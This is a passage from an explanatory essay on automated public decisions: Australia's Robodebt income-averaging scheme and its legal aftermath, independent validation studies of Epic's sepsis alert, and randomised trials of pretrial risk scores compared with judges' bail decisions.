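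The scheme lost money. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, quoted the final report's estimate that it had cost A$971 million in all and A$565 million after savings, which implies savings of about A$406 million.

### The removal of human review

Before Robodebt, when there was a discrepancy, an officer opened the file, looked for an explanation, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detail. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to do this work. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know that they had claimed benefits.

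The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The Royal Commission found that the designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department had reason to expect that averaging would become the usual method. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

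In the housing office, a clerk had to press Accept, whereas Robodebt's designers wanted most cases to go through without an official's approval. The department's staff had handled the 2015 manual version themselves, but they also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. Putting an officer back into the process would have helped only if she had the time and authority to find out what the person had actually earned.

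### The legal advice and the warnings

The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy, while the Department of Human Services ran the scheme. Both received legal advice, which the Royal Commission traced year by year.

| Date | Advice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff added that the debts might be wrong. | The March 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and claimed that no new law was necessary. |
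| Early 2017 | An in-house lawyer at Social Services wrote that officials could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. | Officials gave this advice to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. | Officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. |
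| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt of a woman named Masterton, who had sued. | Human Services recalculated her debt in the hope of ending the case, and took steps to consult the Solicitor-General. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. | The government settled another case, Amato, and stopped raising debts from averages alone in November. |

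Changing the law would have meant altering the basis for benefits people had received years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition. In February 2015 officials told Morrison that the scheme would need legislation. Weeks later the proposal to Cabinet stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income.

By January 2017 newspapers were carrying many reports of false debts. The month before, the Australian Council of Social Services, which represents welfare organisations, had explained the problem with averaging to the human services minister. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately captured the legal requirements, a finding the next minister to read such a complaint could cite. Officials had at first given the Ombudsman only the favourable advice. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, they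 told him that the department had since met its lawyers' concerns by letting recipients correct the tax data, although the plan had included that opportunity from the start.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, also set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. The department did not appeal. It obtained better evidence in the cases it had lost and kept averaging other recipients' incomes. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. Correcting individual debts let the department avoid a public ruling that applied to everyone, which helped it continue averaging incomes.

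### Compensation and findings against officials

In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at a total of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of that total from about 381,000 people. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower.

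The refunds did not compensate people for distress or other losses, and a class action sought damages. Justice Murphy approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reported that he was not convinced the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and the claimants used them to allege misfeasance in public office. This requires that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew or did not care that it would probably cause harm.

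In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier payment. It includes A$475 million in compensation, less the litigation funder's commission and some smaller costs. According to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 people had registered claims. Eligible recipients can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Because the parties settled, no court tried the misfeasance claim. Beach thought the claim was stronger from 2017, when Robodebt's problems were already apparent.

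The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. In March 2026 it cleared four of corrupt conduct and found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officers preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

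The two inquiries differed over Morrison. The Royal Commission concluded that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC cleared him of corruption and blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice.

### Reform of the law on automated decisions

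The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals circulated to ministers include any legal advice on whether the proposals need new legislation. It also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with plain explanations, a clear route to review, and business rules that independent experts could examine. It further recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit such systems.

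The government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, at least in principle. The NACC reports that the changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are now in place. Reform of automated decisions has moved more slowly. According to an April opinion article in The New Daily (2026), nothing had changed on the legal framework or the audit body. The government could accept the recommendations on these without committing itself to a law, because it only had to "consider" both.

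Public consultation on a framework ended in January 2025. In November 2026, the government had still not announced when it would publish a draft, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức. The report cites a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, about a tool that sets levels of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates their needs, and assessors may not correct its result. The centre wants compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent regulator.

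Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026, and the House of Representatives was still considering it in November. It would require agencies to tell people when an automated system had made a decision, explain the basis for it and guarantee a right to review. An explanation would have helped people who received Robodebt notices, which did not show how the department had calculated the debt. But they could already seek review, and the department kept averaging incomes after losing reviews. The Royal Commission's less prominent proposals address that problem more directly, by having the tribunal publish significant rulings on social security and requiring officials to report them to the department's head.

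## The Epic sepsis alert and testing after adoption

The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that uses a hospital patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. A hospital that uses it delegates only the job of picking out patients who need a closer look. Treatment is still left to doctors and nurses, whereas Robodebt's designers tried to keep officials out of most cases. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the program in 2021, when researchers published what they described as its first independent test.

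*Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* cites a US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute figure of 1.7 million American adults getting sepsis each year. Common signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, can resemble those of other conditions. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A program can reread every patient's record several times an hour, which no doctor can do.

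Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. Version 1 of its sepsis model, released in 2018, weighted items in the record, such as age, test results and drugs, and combined them into a score from 0 to 100. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Epic built the model on pooled data from three health care organisations. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, but each hospital chose its own.

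### The 2021 test of version 1

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program gave a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would get 1.

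Epic's own documents and studies it had reported with other health systems gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. In Michigan it was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the program raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 (12%) of them. Those 843 were 33% of all the sepsis cases. Clinicians had already given most of these patients antibiotics in time. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

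Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also denied that the formula was secret, saying that customers could see it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the program would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. It could not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

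Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the study's authors as saying that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. He thought those codes were too imprecise about the onset of sepsis to be useful to a hospital or a patient. This is a validity problem, because a score can predict a billing code well without giving a doctor a timely warning.

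### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better program would raise many false alarms, because most patients do not have sepsis. The base rate is the share of people examined who have the condition. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients develop sepsis, and a program raises an alarm for 80% of those patients (its sensitivity) and no alarm for 90% of the rest (its specificity).

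- 200 patients have sepsis, and the program raises an alarm for 160 of them.
- 9,800 do not, and it raises an alarm for 980 of them.
- Of the 1,140 alarms, 160 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 14%.

With *p* for the base rate, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If 20% of the patients had sepsis, 67% of the same program's alarms would be correct. At a base rate of 2%, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98.4% for half the alarms to be correct. A low base rate is also why false shortfalls outnumbered thefts in the invented Horizon accounts. Overall accuracy hides the problem, since at the 2% base rate a program that never raised an alarm would be correct for 98% of patients, while the one in the example would be correct for only 90%.

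*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a still lower figure in practice. It covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023, where version 1 was running at a threshold of 6. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits, and sepsis began within the next six hours in 550 of them. Its positive predictive value was 7.6% and its sensitivity was 14.7%.

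Counting sepsis at any time in the hospital stay raises these figures to about 31% and 41%. But in half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had started, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics. The order goes into the patient's record, which the program reads, and the score rises. If the patient turns out to have sepsis, the program's prediction counts as correct, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first. Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan between 2018 and 2020 to measure how much of version 1's apparent success might come from this.

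| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria, so an ordinary test that counts scores until the criteria are met still includes many made after a doctor's decision. Without those scores, version 1 did slightly worse than chance. Some of the drop may be because earlier scores are based on less data, but doctors most need the warning early in the illness. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data the model uses reflects clinicians' suspicion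 of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

The criteria themselves may identify sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that developers use to train many such models. An alert two hours before a patient meets that definition could therefore arrive five hours after a doctor would have wanted to begin treatment.

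### Version 2 in four health systems

According to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said in June 2022 that the 2021 study did not reflect its updated model, and that hospitals using the update were getting more timely alerts and fewer false positives. Version 2, released that year, replaces the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using version 2. More than 100 health care organisations still used version 1.

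The first large independent test of version 2 across several health systems appeared in February 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four American health systems, all of which had retrained the model on their own records. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

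| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among the cases analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

This time Epic's own figures, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, held up fairly well. Version 2 beat version 1 in all four systems, where version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 also largely corrected version 1's worst fault, keeping most of its advantage, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

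The differences between hospitals remained. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The model did worse in the two systems whose data came only from large referral hospitals, where patients have more complicated conditions and more of them develop sepsis after admission. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

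Version 2 gives no dependable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total, though doctors may need less help with patients who are already very ill when they arrive. The definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis was never treated did not count as a miss. Because the alerts were live, they could have prompted some of the orders that made a case count as sepsis. The researchers thought this effect was probably small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 arrived.

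### One stay or many predictions

A patient who spends four days in hospital gets several hundred scores, and a researcher has to decide whether to evaluate the program once per stay or once per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both with the same patients in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where version 2 was running without showing staff its scores. These hospitals had not retrained the model.

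For the analysis by stay, they took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed sepsis. For the analysis by prediction, they took the highest score of the previous two hours at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

Suppose a woman's score crosses the threshold on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday afternoon, and sepsis begins on Thursday evening. The analysis by stay counts this as one success and leaves out the alerts on Monday and Tuesday. The analysis by prediction counts one correct alert and two false ones, which is how the nurse on her ward experienced them.

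The AUC was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by prediction. The positive predictive value was 14.5% by stay, or about six false alerts for each true one, and about 4% by prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The analysis by stay is too generous partly because it chooses which score to evaluate using the time sepsis began, which ward staff can't know in advance. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had less time to set off a false alarm.

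Version 2 may work better at other hospitals than the 0.62 suggests. In the four-system study, the AUC also fell when the researchers scored each prediction separately, but only to between 0.75 and 0.85 over 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues mention another study, in which a retrained version scored 0.89 by stay and 0.84 by prediction, and they expect retraining would have improved their own result. The studies' methods differ too much to tell how much of the gap is due to retraining.

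The right unit depends on what the hospital does with the alert. If staff use it to put a patient on a watch list for the rest of her stay, the result by stay is more relevant. A hospital that interrupts a nurse each time the score crosses the threshold should look at the result by prediction.

### How alert fatigue develops

Alert fatigue occurs when staff see so many false or redundant alerts that they begin to dismiss them without looking. If a ward gets 24 false alerts for each true one, and each alert takes five minutes to check, staff spend about two hours finding one case. A nurse who dismisses all 25 will be right 24 times, so she learns to ignore them. Dismissing the one true alert is under-reliance, and the patient may die as a result.

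A sepsis program helps fewer patients when staff ignore some of its alerts. Suppose it catches 60% of sepsis cases, but staff can't tell good alerts from bad and act on only half of them. It then helps with only 30% of cases, although its measured sensitivity is still 60%. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might usefully balance alert fatigue against better decisions. Neither version came near that in any of the tests.

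Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC by prediction fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and the mute then suppresses the alert that would have come in time.

The number of alerts can also change without warning, so a threshold that a ward tolerates could overwhelm it a few months later. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alerts when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations.

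An alert with a low positive predictive value can still be useful, because two hours of checking is worthwhile if it saves someone from sepsis, which contributes to about a third of American hospital deaths. But the alert must find patients whom staff would otherwise have treated late, and it found few of them in the 2021 study. These studies also counted alerts without measuring how often staff ignored them, so harm from alert fatigue is plausible but unmeasured.

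### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

Research on sepsis alerts in general is more encouraging than the tests of Epic's model. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death in emergency departments with an alert system. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies from different parts of the hospital and found a 29% reduction. In intensive care, the estimated reduction was only 10%, and the data were compatible with no benefit.

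Only six of those 36 studies were randomised. Many of the others compared a hospital before and after it introduced an alert, but the hospital may also have trained staff or changed its treatment rules at the same time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* makes a related point about TREWS, a different sepsis alert. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. But the quick responses were not assigned at random, and the patients who got them may have differed in other ways. Random assignment deals with this problem, and Swedish researchers used it to test AI in breast cancer screening.

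How a hospital uses the alert may matter as much as the score. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that mortality fell after emergency departments introduced the COMPOSER model. Nurses received its alerts and decided whether to involve a doctor, which they did for about 55% of alerts. The researchers think this helped patients get antibiotics on time while sparing doctors unnecessary alerts.

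This evidence partly supports hospitals that did not want to wait for a perfect test, but it does not show that Epic's alert has the same effect. Neither 2026 study of version 2 was designed to measure survival.

### How many hospitals test their models

Before showing staff any alerts, a hospital can run the model in the background for a few months, as the Boston hospitals did. It can then compare the scores with what happened to its patients and choose an alert threshold that gives its wards no more alerts than they can handle. Researchers call this local validation.

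Most American hospitals say they have tested predictive models on local data. In a 2024 national survey described in ASTP/ONC's *Hospital trends in the use, evaluation, and governance of predictive AI*, a US government brief, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those users, 82% had tested the accuracy of at least a few models on their own or their health system's data, including 71% who had tested all or most of them, and 15% did not know.

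For 2023 the same brief gives 80% and 63%. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports an academic analysis of the 2023 survey that put the share at 61%, which seems to be the stricter count. Testing has probably become more thorough since then, but about half of hospitals did not answer the 2024 survey. That survey also had no question about whether hospitals tested before or after adoption, or what they did if a model failed.

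The hospitals least able to cope with a bad alert are also less likely to test their models. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent ones. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that researchers on the 2023 analysis listed cost, a lack of technical skill and the absence of any financial incentive among the possible reasons. Small hospitals usually buy their models from their records software supplier, which could run the silent test for them and share the results before switching the alerts on.

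## Pretrial risk scores compared with judges

A criminal court that rejects a risk score must still decide whether a defendant goes home before trial, pays bail or stays in jail, just as doctors must still look for sepsis after their hospital switches off a poor sepsis alert. In American courts, this decision depends heavily on predicting whether the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or commit a crime. A pretrial risk score estimates the chance of this from information such as age and past convictions. Bail is therefore a good test of the argument that waiting harms people, since the alternative to the score is a judge who also makes mistakes.

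### Formulas and experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the general comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks over the information about a person and reaches a judgement, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule such as an equation combines the information in the same way every time. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies of the two methods and found that the mechanical one was almost always at least as accurate. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that the expert was more accurate in no more than 5% of them.

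Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that mechanical predictions were on average about 10% more accurate than experts' predictions. The mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so experts did about as well or better in more than half.

These studies compared two ways of combining information. They did not show that experts are bad at collecting it, and someone still has to interview the patient or notice that a defendant's sister has come to court to offer him a room. They also did not test what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and can ignore it, which is how courts use risk scores. A more accurate prediction may not improve a decision if none of the available choices would change what the person does.

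### Simulated gains in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to compare judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning program's ranking of defendants by risk. In their main results, "crime" meant failing to appear in court. In their simulations, using the program's ranking to choose whom to jail could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The program could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

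These figures are hard to calculate because nobody observes what a detained person would have done if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose two men have identical records, but one has a sister who will drive him to court and the other told the arresting officer that he would leave the state. The judge releases the first and jails the second. The first man turns up for trial, and a researcher who assumes the second would have done the same will underestimate the risk of releasing him.

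Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assigned cases more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict one each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The program then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. Because all 90 were released, the researcher can look up what those ten did instead of guessing, and finds that six missed court. Jailing those ten would have left 80 people free, 12 of whom missed court, compared with the strict judge's 15. The program therefore does better than the strict judge at the same jailing rate.

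This method can only test a program that jails more people than the lenient judge did, because it cannot show how defendants whom even lenient judges jailed would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated those defendants' behaviour from that of released people with the same recorded characteristics, then varied the estimates to allow for things that judges had seen but the records left out. The headline figures depend on these estimates, because the program would have released many people whom judges had jailed.

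The study also identified judges' errors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk rather than jailing only the next riskiest people. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it applied their habits consistently.

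Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan, two of Kleinberg's co-authors, use such findings to argue that the existing system is inconsistent and often mistaken. Ashesh Rambachan reached a narrower conclusion in a later analysis of the same data, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Automating only the decisions where they made these mistakes improved the results, but whether automating every decision improved them depended on how one weighed jailing against misconduct.

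### The accuracy of scores in use

Few courts use anything like the New York program. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods, and they could identify only one real-world use of advanced machine learning to predict crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs (the ranking measure from the sepsis studies) between 0.64 and 0.73. Few validation studies report calibration, so a court often cannot tell whether a stated 30% risk is accurate.

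Accuracy also varies from place to place. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), by the research firm PRA, uses 4,570 cases in South Dakota to examine the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score used in dozens of American jurisdictions. PRA reports that the PSA predicted new arrests fairly well there but predicted missed court dates poorly, so it would have been little help to a court deciding whom to remind about a hearing. New arrests are also an imperfect measure, because they have the same gaps as the police records used in predictive policing.

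Another well-known score, COMPAS, did only slightly better than untrained people in one experiment. For *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years in 62% of cases, and COMPAS did so in 65%. But unlike judges, the participants learned after each answer whether it was correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in later experiments without immediate feedback. Participants in all these experiments also worked from tidy summaries, whereas a judge has to pick out what matters from police reports and statements.

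COMPAS is best known for a dispute about race that began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Its maker answered that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true. In this invented example, a score is tested on 1,000 people from each of two groups:

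| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| People labelled high-risk | 600 | 300 |
| Of those, people who reoffend | 400 (67%) | 200 (67%) |
| Correct predictions overall | 70% | 70% |
| People who do not reoffend but get a high-risk label | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 600 (17%) |

A court that looked only at the 70% figure would not see that people in Group A who did not reoffend were more than twice as likely to be mislabelled. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can equalise all of these measures.

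### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the PSA between mid-2017 and the end of 2019 to test how the score affects judges' decisions, which accuracy tests do not show. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived. This in effect randomised which hearings had the score, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). A judicial officer called a commissioner then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which let the defendant go without paying.

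The PSA scores, from 1 to 6, a defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and flags a raised risk of violence. It uses nine factors, mostly criminal history, and does not use race or sex. A second set of rules, which each county adapts to its own law and resources, turns the scores into a recommendation that the commissioner may ignore.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. This is what happened to defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest:

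| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score available | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Score not available | 58% | 19% | 23% |

The changed decisions did not lead to different outcomes. Police arrested 28% of defendants for a new offence in the cases with the score and 27% in the cases without it. The researchers also found no significant change in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

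They offered two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail itself may also have had little effect. They estimated that it could change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, and that the rest would have come to court, or failed to, whatever the commissioner decided. If that is correct, replacing the commissioner with a perfect predictor would have made little difference to these outcomes, although it might have spared many people from paying bail.

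*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data from 1,891 of the cases to test whether the score made commissioners more accurate. Here a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. False positives raise the missing-outcome problem again, because nobody knows how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

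Randomisation makes it possible to measure the difference between the two groups anyway. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants:

- Without the score, 750 get a signature bond. Police rearrest 150 of them, and the other 600 stay out of trouble.
- With the score, 740 get a signature bond. Police rearrest 145 of them, and the other 595 stay out of trouble.

False negatives have fallen by five. Defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If five fewer of those people got a signature bond, five more had to post bail unnecessarily, so false positives have risen by five and the total number of errors is unchanged. The researcher can work this out without knowing the total number of false positives.

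In the real data, too, the score made no significant difference to the share of wrong decisions. Commissioners' decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 30% of cases when they had not seen it and 25% when they had, but seeing it did not make them noticeably better at judging when to overrule it.

The researchers also estimated the results of following the score's recommendation in every case. No defendants in the trial were treated that way, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits, but these still showed that the score alone produced more false positives than the commissioners. This depends partly on where the county set its cut-offs. In cases decided without the score, commissioners imposed cash bail on 25.2% of defendants, while the PSA would have recommended it for 36.5%. However, the study found no clear reduction in the number of people missed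 who went on to cause trouble, which a harsher rule should have produced.

Which errors matter more is a question of values, so Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weighting a false positive anywhere from a hundredth as heavily as a false negative to a hundred times as heavily. For missed court dates, the commissioners were clearly preferable to the score alone once unnecessary bail was weighted at least 1.63 times as heavily as a missed date. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the score alone was not clearly better at any ratio. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioners when given the same facts, though we can't infer much about current models from one that old.

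### Harsher judges in Utah

The same score can be harsher than one set of judges and more lenient than another. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second randomised trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision online from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. They set cash bail against the score's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score, compared with 46.1% when they did.

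The more harm one thinks cash bail does, the more the results favour giving judges the score. Imai and colleagues also object that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, while the judge needs to know whether bail would change that. Two defendants may each have a 30% chance of a new arrest without bail. If bail would reduce the first one's chance to 5% but not change the second's, their risk scores are identical, although bail makes sense only for the first. For others, bail might even make an arrest more likely, for example if they lose their job because of a few days in jail.

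This is a validity problem, and better predictions of the same quantity won't solve it. The paper proposes a "triage score" that would compare a defendant's likely behaviour under each possible decision and count the harm of unnecessary bail, but it does not build one for courts to use. A triage score would be harder to test than a risk score, because nobody can observe a defendant's behaviour under two decisions at once.

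### When judges overrule the score

Judges may overrule a score because they dislike algorithms, know something it leaves out, or have an aim other than preventing crime. Virginia provides an example of the third reason, though in sentencing rather than bail. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a score that Virginia introduced to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), they found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time.

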